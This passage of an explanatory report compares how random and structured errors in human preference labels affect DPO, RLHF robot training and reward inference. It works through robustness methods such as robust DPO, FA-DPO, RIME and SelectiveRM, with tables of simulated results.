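To compare the harm, suppose a developer always picks the answer the label favours and loses the value gap whenever the label is wrong. The first two datasets have the same mix of gaps as the third, averaging 0.64, and their errors are unrelated to the gap.

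| Dataset | Two judges agree | Wrong after a vote of five | Value lost per pair, one label | Value lost per pair, vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 68% | 5.8% | 0.128 | 0.037 |
| Length-biased | 86% | 18.9% | 0.128 | 0.121 |
| Near-tie | 80% | 20.0% | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Voting removes most of the uniform errors. On the length-biased pairs it raises the error rate from 80% to 94%, which cancels almost three-quarters of the gain elsewhere. It does not reduce errors on the coin tosses, but those errors lose little value anyway. With one label per pair, uniform flips lose 6.4 times as much value as the near-tie errors. With nine labels per pair, voting cuts the loss from uniform flips to 0.013, which is less than the loss from near-tie errors.

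The length-biased dataset also has the highest agreement between judges, at 86%. A developer who assumed random flips would infer from this that only about 8% of the labels were wrong.

If the developer knows the true rate of 20% and applies the corrected loss, then with unlimited labels, training moves the model's probability for the right answer toward (observed − 0.2)/0.6.

| Dataset and pairs | Labels favouring the right answer | Corrected estimate |
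|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 80% | 1.00 |
| Length-biased, worse answer longer | 20% | 0 |
| Length-biased, other pairs | 95% | 1.25 |
| Near-tie, close pairs | 50% | 0.50 |
| Near-tie, clear pairs | 100% | 1.33 |

The correction works perfectly on uniform flips. On the length-biased pairs, it turns an 80% preference for the wrong answer into certainty that the wrong answer is better. On the other pairs in that dataset, its target probability for the right answer is 1.25, which is impossible, so the loss keeps falling without limit as the scores move apart. The average target would not reveal the problem, because four-fifths of 1.25 plus one-fifth of 0 is 1, which is correct for the dataset as a whole.

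A filter that discards labels with high loss also fails on the length-biased pairs. A model that fits those labels well gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.8. A wrong label then has a loss of 0.22 and a correct label has a loss of 1.61, so the filter drops the correct labels first.

Even with random flips, such filters depend on a model that is already accurate. Liang and colleagues prove that, for the DPO loss to separate a correct label from a flipped one reliably, the model's probabilities must be closer to their final values than

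(1 − 2e)/2 × (p₁ + p₂ − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the clean probabilities of the right answers on the two pairs. With a 30% flip rate and clean probabilities of 60%, the model must be within four percentage points.

### Estimating the error rate for each pair

A developer who knew the error rate on every pair could repair the length-biased dataset. For the fifth of pairs with 80% errors, the formula gives (0.2 − 0.8)/(1 − 1.6) = 1, the correct value. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, try to learn these rates from the data. They replace the constant error rate in Christiano and colleagues' form of the loss with e(x), which they estimate from the length of the answers, how predictable they are to the language model, and the scores it gives them. Training alternates between updating the estimate of e(x) and the language model.

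A label's influence under this loss depends on its estimated error rate. It is the ordinary DPO weight multiplied by

(1 − 2e(x))P / ((1 − 2e(x))P + e(x))

where P is the model's current probability for the recorded winner. At e(x) = 0 the factor is 1. At one half it is zero, so the label has no effect. Above one half it becomes negative, and the model learns the opposite of what the label records. Robust DPO can't do this, because it applies the same correction to every label.

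Xu and colleagues prove that their method recovers what the model would have learned from clean labels, provided the estimates of e(x) are accurate. They also prove that those estimates converge quickly, provided the model already predicts the clean probabilities. Each proof therefore assumes the other's conclusion. Starting from a reasonably good model may be enough in practice, but the proofs don't show how good it has to be. If the model starts out with the same bias as the judges, it will give the biased labels high probability, and the method will have no basis for assigning them a high error rate.

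The choice of features also makes errors from length bias hard to estimate. Xu and colleagues use only features that stay the same when the two answers trade places, such as the average length and the absolute difference in length. These features have the same values whether the better answer is the longer or the shorter one. Judges who favour long answers will make many errors when the better answer is shorter and few when it is longer, so an estimate based on length alone gives both cases the same error rate, which is wrong for both.

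### When the model of the judge is slightly wrong

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters whether small mistakes in the model lead to only small mistakes in the inferred rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for demonstrations, in which a system watches a person perform a task and infers the rewards that best explain the person's actions. It uses KL divergence to measure how far real behaviour departs from the assumed model. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

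Even a tiny difference between how people actually behave and how the model assumes they behave can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Take any task with continuous actions, such as how much power to give an engine, and any set of recorded actions. However small the allowed divergence, some pattern of human behaviour stays within it but makes the squared error in the inferred reward parameters more than half the largest value possible. The error therefore has no limit if the range of possible rewards has none.

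The proof adds a very narrow spike of probability at exactly the actions in the data. The spikes hardly change the person's overall behaviour, but they completely change which rewards best explain the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice. The construction also doesn't carry over directly to preference labels, because a choice between two answers has no continuous range in which to place a narrow spike.

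Under an extra assumption, they prove a much more reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Halving the divergence halves the bound. The constant c is the minimum curvature of an action's log-probability as the reward parameters change, and the proof requires c to be positive. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this condition fails.

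For Bradley–Terry choices, the curvature with respect to the score difference is P(1 − P). It is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 when the model is 99% sure, so the bound is about 25 times looser in the second case. A similar constant appears in Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee for robust DPO.

Hong and colleagues also derive bounds for particular biases, including one for a person who undervalues future rewards. These bounds can be too loose to use. For example, if there are four possible actions, rewards never exceed 1, and the person discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step while the model assumes 0.99, the upper bound on the divergence is 720, which rules out almost nothing.

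Their experiments are more encouraging than that bound. The researchers simulated people who undervalued the future, misjudged how their actions affected the world or were still learning the task, and in each case small divergences led to small reward errors. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. The error in the inferred rewards shrank as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the players' real behaviour. However, the intermediate models were mixtures of those two extremes, so each change brought the model closer to the real behaviour. A researcher who corrects one human bias and misses another may not see such steady progress.

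The bound's main limitation for structured errors in preference labels is that it is useful only when the divergence is small. In the length-biased dataset, judges pick the right answer 20% of the time on a fifth of the pairs, whereas under 20% random flips they would pick it 80% of the time.

### Guarantees against any set of flips

A worst-case guarantee does not require a model of the judge. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* limits the harm from any set of at most K wrong labels, whether they come from an attacker, a bias or chance, but the developer has to supply K.

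In the simplified language models that Chowdhury and colleagues also analyse, flipping a label changes its contribution to each training step by a fixed amount, which depends on how different the two answers' features are but not on the model's current state. The developer can therefore calculate before training how much harm each label could do if it were wrong, without knowing which labels are wrong. The method drops the K pairs that could do the most harm, so any wrong labels that remain are among the less harmful ones.

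Dropping correct labels also distorts training, and the guarantee counts both effects. Suppose all pairs have the same potential for harm, s. The bound on how far a training step can differ from the step that clean data would produce is then

s × [2K/N + K/(N − K)]

where N is the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs and a budget of 100 wrong labels, this is 3% of s. With a budget of 2,000, it is 65% of s, and s is also the most that a training step on clean data could measure. The guarantee is therefore strong against a small attack but weak at the noise rates that researchers report for human labels. To extend it from single steps to the finished model, the paper also has to assume that the parameters stay within a limited distance of their starting point.

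Structured errors count towards the budget like any others. If the length-biased dataset has one label on each of 10,000 pairs, about 2,000 of them are wrong, and the guarantee applies only if the budget K is at least that large. The labels are a poor guide to the right K, because a developer who inferred the error rate from the agreement between judges would set a budget of only about 800.

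## Simulations that inject structured errors

A simulation can measure how much harm structured errors do in a training run, where labels are limited and the model learns gradually. Researchers start with correct labels, choose which ones to reverse, and compare the result with that of random flips at the same rate.

### Errors that depend on the clips

Li and colleagues ran this comparison on simulated robots. They reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels and trained each robot with RIME, the method that sets aside or reverses labels contradicting its reward model. They repeated every condition five times. Besides random flips, they built several kinds of structured error:

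- Similarity errors fall on pairs of clips that are alike. One version compares the clips' recorded data directly, and another first compresses each clip with a neural network.
- Torque errors depend on how much harder one robot drives its joints than the other, since violent movement can look unstable and confuse a judge.
- Small-gap errors fall on pairs to which the reward model currently gives nearly equal scores.
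- Hybrid errors fall on pairs that combine a small gap with similarity or with a difference in torque.
- Adversarial errors fall where the reward model already leans towards the wrong answer, so that RIME's filter is least likely to notice them.

The table shows the average final reward on three tasks for random flips and six of the eight structured types.

| Errors | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 40% |
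|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 | 575 | 102 |
| Similarity, direct | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 | 443 | 89 |
| Similarity, compressed | 884 | 94 | 601 | 212 | 402 | 130 |
| Torque | 905 | 271 | 642 | 114 | 568 | 107 |
| Small gap | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 | 460 | 120 |
| Small gap and direct similarity | 762 | 170 | 562 | 0 | 326 | 91 |
| Small gap and torque | 728 | 90 | 522 | 79 | 478 | 58 |

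At 10% noise, structured errors did more harm than random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons, or 83%. The share was 46% at 20% noise, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%.

The 83% is weaker evidence than it appears. All eight comparisons on a task use the same random-flip result, which is an average of only five runs. On Quadruped, random flips averaged 575 with a standard deviation of 270, and torque errors count as more harmful than random flips because they scored 568. At 10% noise, none of the 24 differences reaches twice its standard error.

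Three robot-arm tasks provide better evidence. On these tasks, structured errors led to worse results in all 15 comparisons at 10% noise, and 11 of the differences were more than twice their standard error. On the Hammer task, direct similarity errors reduced the average reward from 4,058 to 1,378.

Some structured errors were less harmful than random flips. On Walker at 30% noise, the robot earned 363 with random flips, 625 with torque errors and 663 with compressed similarity errors. Even adversarial errors did less harm than random flips on Walker at every noise rate. This may be because a wrong label changes the scores less when it already partly matches the model's prediction.

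The type of error mattered most at high noise rates. On Button Press with 40% of labels wrong, the robot scored 1,238 with random flips, 68 with small-gap errors and 2,907 when the errors depended on how far the arm moved. Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the type of noise does not matter doesn't extend to these errors.

### Why small-gap errors are so harmful

The simulation of the small-gap judge reverses every label on the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps until it reaches the chosen noise rate. The error rate on those pairs is therefore 100%, whereas a person who can't tell two clips apart will guess and be right half the time. The simulated rate is also above the one-half limit that the mathematical guarantees require.

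Reversing every close pair can also create cycles. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and only A and C are far enough apart to keep their correct label. The labels then favour B over A, C over B, and A over C. If each pair has the same number of labels, a Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score. This may be why the robot in Cheetah learned almost nothing from small-gap errors at 40% noise.

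RIME's filter can't find these errors either, because a correct label and a wrong one get the same surprise score when the reward model rates a pair at 50–50.

Human errors on close comparisons should do less harm than the injected small-gap errors, which also depend on the predictions of the model being trained. Annotators never see those predictions. This pattern of injected errors can defeat the filter, but it doesn't resemble the near-random choices people made when two lines differed by one pixel.

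The errors that combined a small gap with torque may also be less harmful than they appear. They did more harm than random flips in all 12 conditions on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped. But Li and colleagues tried several weightings of the two factors and used what they call the optimum for each task and noise rate, apparently meaning the most harmful.

### Does the filter still help?

Li and colleagues also trained robots with three methods that have no filter, and report that these can outperform RIME in most settings. This comparison is demanding because RIME must beat all three. If the four methods were equally good, RIME would come first only a quarter of the time. It had the highest average in 39 of the 84 conditions with structured errors on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped.

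Comparing RIME with PEBBLE, the method it was built on, tests the filter more directly. The table shows how often RIME's average reward in the paper was higher than PEBBLE's.

| Task | Structured errors | Random flips |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 20 of 28 | 1 of 4 |
| Cheetah | 10 of 28 | 3 of 4 |
| Quadruped | 24 of 28 | 4 of 4 |
| Three robot-arm tasks | 39 of 48 | 12 of 12 |

The filter was designed for random flips. It usually helped with structured errors too, but less reliably. On Cheetah, it performed worse than PEBBLE at every noise rate when the errors fell on small gaps, alone or combined with direct similarity. Results varied widely between runs, so many individual wins and losses could be due to chance.

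SURF, another unfiltered method, often did worst. It uses its own reward model to label extra pairs, which can spread the original errors.

Filtering out likely errors helped when the researchers knew what kind of error to expect. On Walker with similarity errors, they ranked the pairs by how likely the simulated judge was to mislabel them and dropped the most likely errors before training. When they also knew the noise rate, they dropped that share of the pairs, and the robot consistently did better than with RIME alone. When they didn't know the rate, they dropped half the pairs, which helped at 30% and 40% noise. To use this method, a developer would first have to find out which pairs people get wrong.

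### A judge that was wrong 46% of the time

In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the simulated judge with Qwen 2.5 VL models, which can interpret images. The models compared pictures from CartPole, a task in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. In the table, rewards closer to zero are better.

| Judge | Wrong labels | Reward with the judge's labels | Reward with random flips at the same rate |
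|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| 32 billion parameters | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| 72 billion parameters | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest model mislabeled almost half the comparisons, yet the cart still learned to balance the pole. With the same share of labels flipped at random, the cart failed completely. The model's labels worked better because most of its mistakes involved nearly identical images, such as two poles leaning at almost the same angle, and it could still tell an upright pole from a falling one.

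Suppose a judge guesses at random on the 92% of pairs where the two options look the same to it, and is always right on the other 8%. Its overall error rate is 46%, but its labels on the clear pairs are completely reliable. If 46% of labels were instead flipped at random, each label would have only a 54% chance of favouring the better option, even on the clear pairs, which matter most.

In the other two rows, at error rates of 7% and 0.8%, the cart instead learned less from the judges' labels than from labels with random flips. These differences may be due to chance, because each of the larger models had only one training run. Even so, the experiment doesn't show that a judge's natural errors are generally safer than random ones.

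The same models also judged a task in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal. Their error rates ranged from 30% to 46%, and the robot failed to learn the task from either their labels or randomly flipped ones. Many mistakes again involved similar images. In others, the model missed a ball that was partly hidden by the goal or already inside it. A person could miss the ball too, and this kind of error can occur on a pair with a large value gap.

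### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, should suit structured errors because it estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. The table shows how often a one-billion-parameter model identified the better answer in unaltered test pairs from HH_Golden, a dialogue dataset. In the table, Robust DPO is Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for a constant flip rate.

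| Training labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

Plain DPO's accuracy stayed close to the share of unflipped training labels, which suggests that the model learned the pattern of flips and applied it to the test pairs. If the flips had been random at these rates, the better answer in every pair would still have been more likely to be labeled as preferred, so a model with enough data should have kept most of its accuracy. The constant-rate correction did little better than plain DPO at a 30% flip rate and slightly worse at 40%.

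FA-DPO's near-perfect recovery depends on how the researchers created the errors. They calculated a flip probability for each pair, using the same features and the same kind of formula as FA-DPO, and flipped every pair whose probability was above 0.8. Once FA-DPO has fit this rule, it can treat those labels as reversed and recover the original data almost exactly.

Xu and colleagues make the test less favourable by letting the estimator use only the length features. This is only a mild handicap, because the estimator still has the right kind of formula and some of the right inputs. The experiment also doesn't test a judge who favours long answers, because the length features don't show which answer is longer.

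HH_Golden makes wrong labels unusually easy to find. Its preferred and rejected answers come from different sources, and a model trained on the original labels can tell them apart 99% of the time. On UltraFeedback, which is harder, FA-DPO's accuracy was 71% with 40% of labels flipped, compared with 54% for the next-best method and 52% for DPO. FA-DPO's accuracy was lower (67%) with only 10% of labels flipped, perhaps because more flips make the rule easier to learn.

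Better accuracy did not always produce much better answers. In the same UltraFeedback test with 40% flips, an AI judge preferred the FA-DPO model's answers to the starting model's answers in 69.8% of comparisons, compared with 64.4% for DPO. FA-DPO's lead was larger in some other tests. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it won 68.5% of comparisons, while the best alternatives won 56.1%.

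In the tests with no added flips, the only errors were those already in the datasets. FA-DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback was 66.9%, against 67.0% for plain DPO. On HH_Golden it was 88.7%, against 88.4% for the best alternative. FA-DPO was also 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the next-best method on UltraFeedback. These results suggest that the large gains in the other tests came from matching the injected pattern, although the original datasets may also have contained too few errors for any method to gain much.

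FA-DPO also needed a good starting point, as its proofs implied. At a 20% flip rate on HH_Golden, its accuracy was 97% to 99% when training began with a round of ordinary DPO and 77% to 85% when it did not.

### Removing labels that disagree with similar examples

Pan and colleagues also argue that error rates vary from one example to another. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport to match labelled answers with the reward model's predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch is small when the texts are similar and the prediction agrees with the label. The method leaves a chosen share of the labels unmatched, starting with those that match worst, and trains on the rest.

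Suppose ten similar answers are all good, and annotators wrongly label one of them bad. The reward model will probably predict that all ten are good, so the wrong label will disagree with its prediction and the method can drop it.

The method works best when errors are scattered among similar texts, but a shared human bias would cluster them. If ten similar answers are all wrong but sound confident, and annotators label eight of them good for that reason, the reward model will probably learn to call such answers good. The two correct labels will then have the higher loss.

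The experiments mostly tested scattered errors. The researchers labeled each answer good or bad based on its rating, then flipped 20% of the good labels and 20% of the bad ones. Further tests used rates from 5% to 20%, some with different rates for good and bad labels. In these tests, the chance of a flip depended on an answer's label but not on its text, so they don't show that the method can handle the errors that motivated it.

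On random flips, the method did well. The table shows how much of the variation in the original labels each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best alternative | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 9% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 46% | 46% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64% | 75% | 77% |

An existing method for noisy labels achieved most of the same improvement over ordinary training. The benefits were modest when Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen 2.5. Its rate of safe responses to one set of harmful requests rose from 72.7% with ordinary reward training to 74.5% with SelectiveRM. On two other sets, it rose from 21.7% to 26.8% and from 65.8% to 68.4%.

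### When a bias is treated as noise

An earlier simulation shows why the difference between bias and noise matters. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people performing tasks and had a program infer what they valued from their actions. Each simulated person departed from perfect rationality in one of eight ways, including optimism, loss aversion, short-sightedness and random noise.

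When the program knew the correct bias, biased behaviour was often more informative than perfect behaviour. In small random environments, this was true of every type of bias except loss aversion, for at least some strengths and with enough data.

A driving task illustrates why. The simulated driver had one of four sets of priorities, including different preferences for speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four, so watching this driver revealed almost nothing about its priorities. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. Averaged on a log scale, the probability the program gave the true priorities was about 50% after observing the three-step driver and 25%, the same as guessing, after observing the seven-step driver.

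The results reversed when the program treated the bias as ordinary noise, using a model like Bradley–Terry. Its conclusions could then be less accurate than its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because she has not considered a larger one further away, and the program concludes that she values the two almost equally. Using this wrong model reduced accuracy by much more than the difference between one correctly modelled bias and another.

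An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. If the program assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it usually did better than with the noise model. It also did better when it assumed the wrong one of two forms of short-sightedness. This is encouraging for developers, who are unlikely to learn exactly how biased their annotators are.

Most of these results concern demonstrations in small tasks, not preference labels, but one of the paper's proofs applies to a choice between two options. If a judge always picks the better option, the learner can tell only which one is better. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks it more often as the value gap grows, so the learner can also work out the size of the gap from enough repeated choices. Some inconsistency in human labels can therefore be useful if the learner models it correctly.

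### Simulators fitted to human choices

The researchers in these studies designed the error patterns themselves instead of estimating them from human choices. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) similarly replaces some simulated raters with ones that follow three chosen bias patterns. Its system handles some noise but performs poorly under systematic distortions. Such tests can show that a method fails on a particular pattern, but not how often people produce that pattern. Li and colleagues leave that question to future studies of non-expert judges.

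A better test would fit a simulator to people's choices, use it to label new pairs, and compare the results with those from random flips at the same rate. Existing models could serve as a starting point. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) extends Luce's model to let an option's appeal depend on the other options offered, and fits it to real choices. *Pacos* (2023) predicts when a person's preference will reverse as the options change, and it made better predictions than earlier methods on data collected from users. Both models could reproduce context effects, but neither is designed to reproduce mistakes about the content of a long answer.

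Other simulators imitate individual annotators. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) does this using each person's earlier judgements. Its helpfulness and harmlessness datasets each contain 2,100 judgements, 100 from each of 21 trained annotators. The researchers varied the order of the answers to control for position bias. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), models trained on annotators' past work imitated their labels and explanations much better than models given only a description or a few examples. That study shows that some differences between annotators are stable enough to learn, though it did not use preference labels.

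A simulator can match people's overall preferences without making the same errors. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated and human rankings of AI models in 1,855 trials with 497 people. The scores fitted to the two sets of rankings correlated at 0.99. But random errors that cancel out across trials could leave these scores almost unchanged, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether the simulator and the people disagree with the consensus on the same trials.

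*PRISM-X* therefore also compares the rankings trial by trial, using people's self-consistency as a benchmark. The option a person rated highest matched the one they ranked first in only 69% of trials. A realistic simulator should be about as inconsistent as people are, and on the same comparisons.
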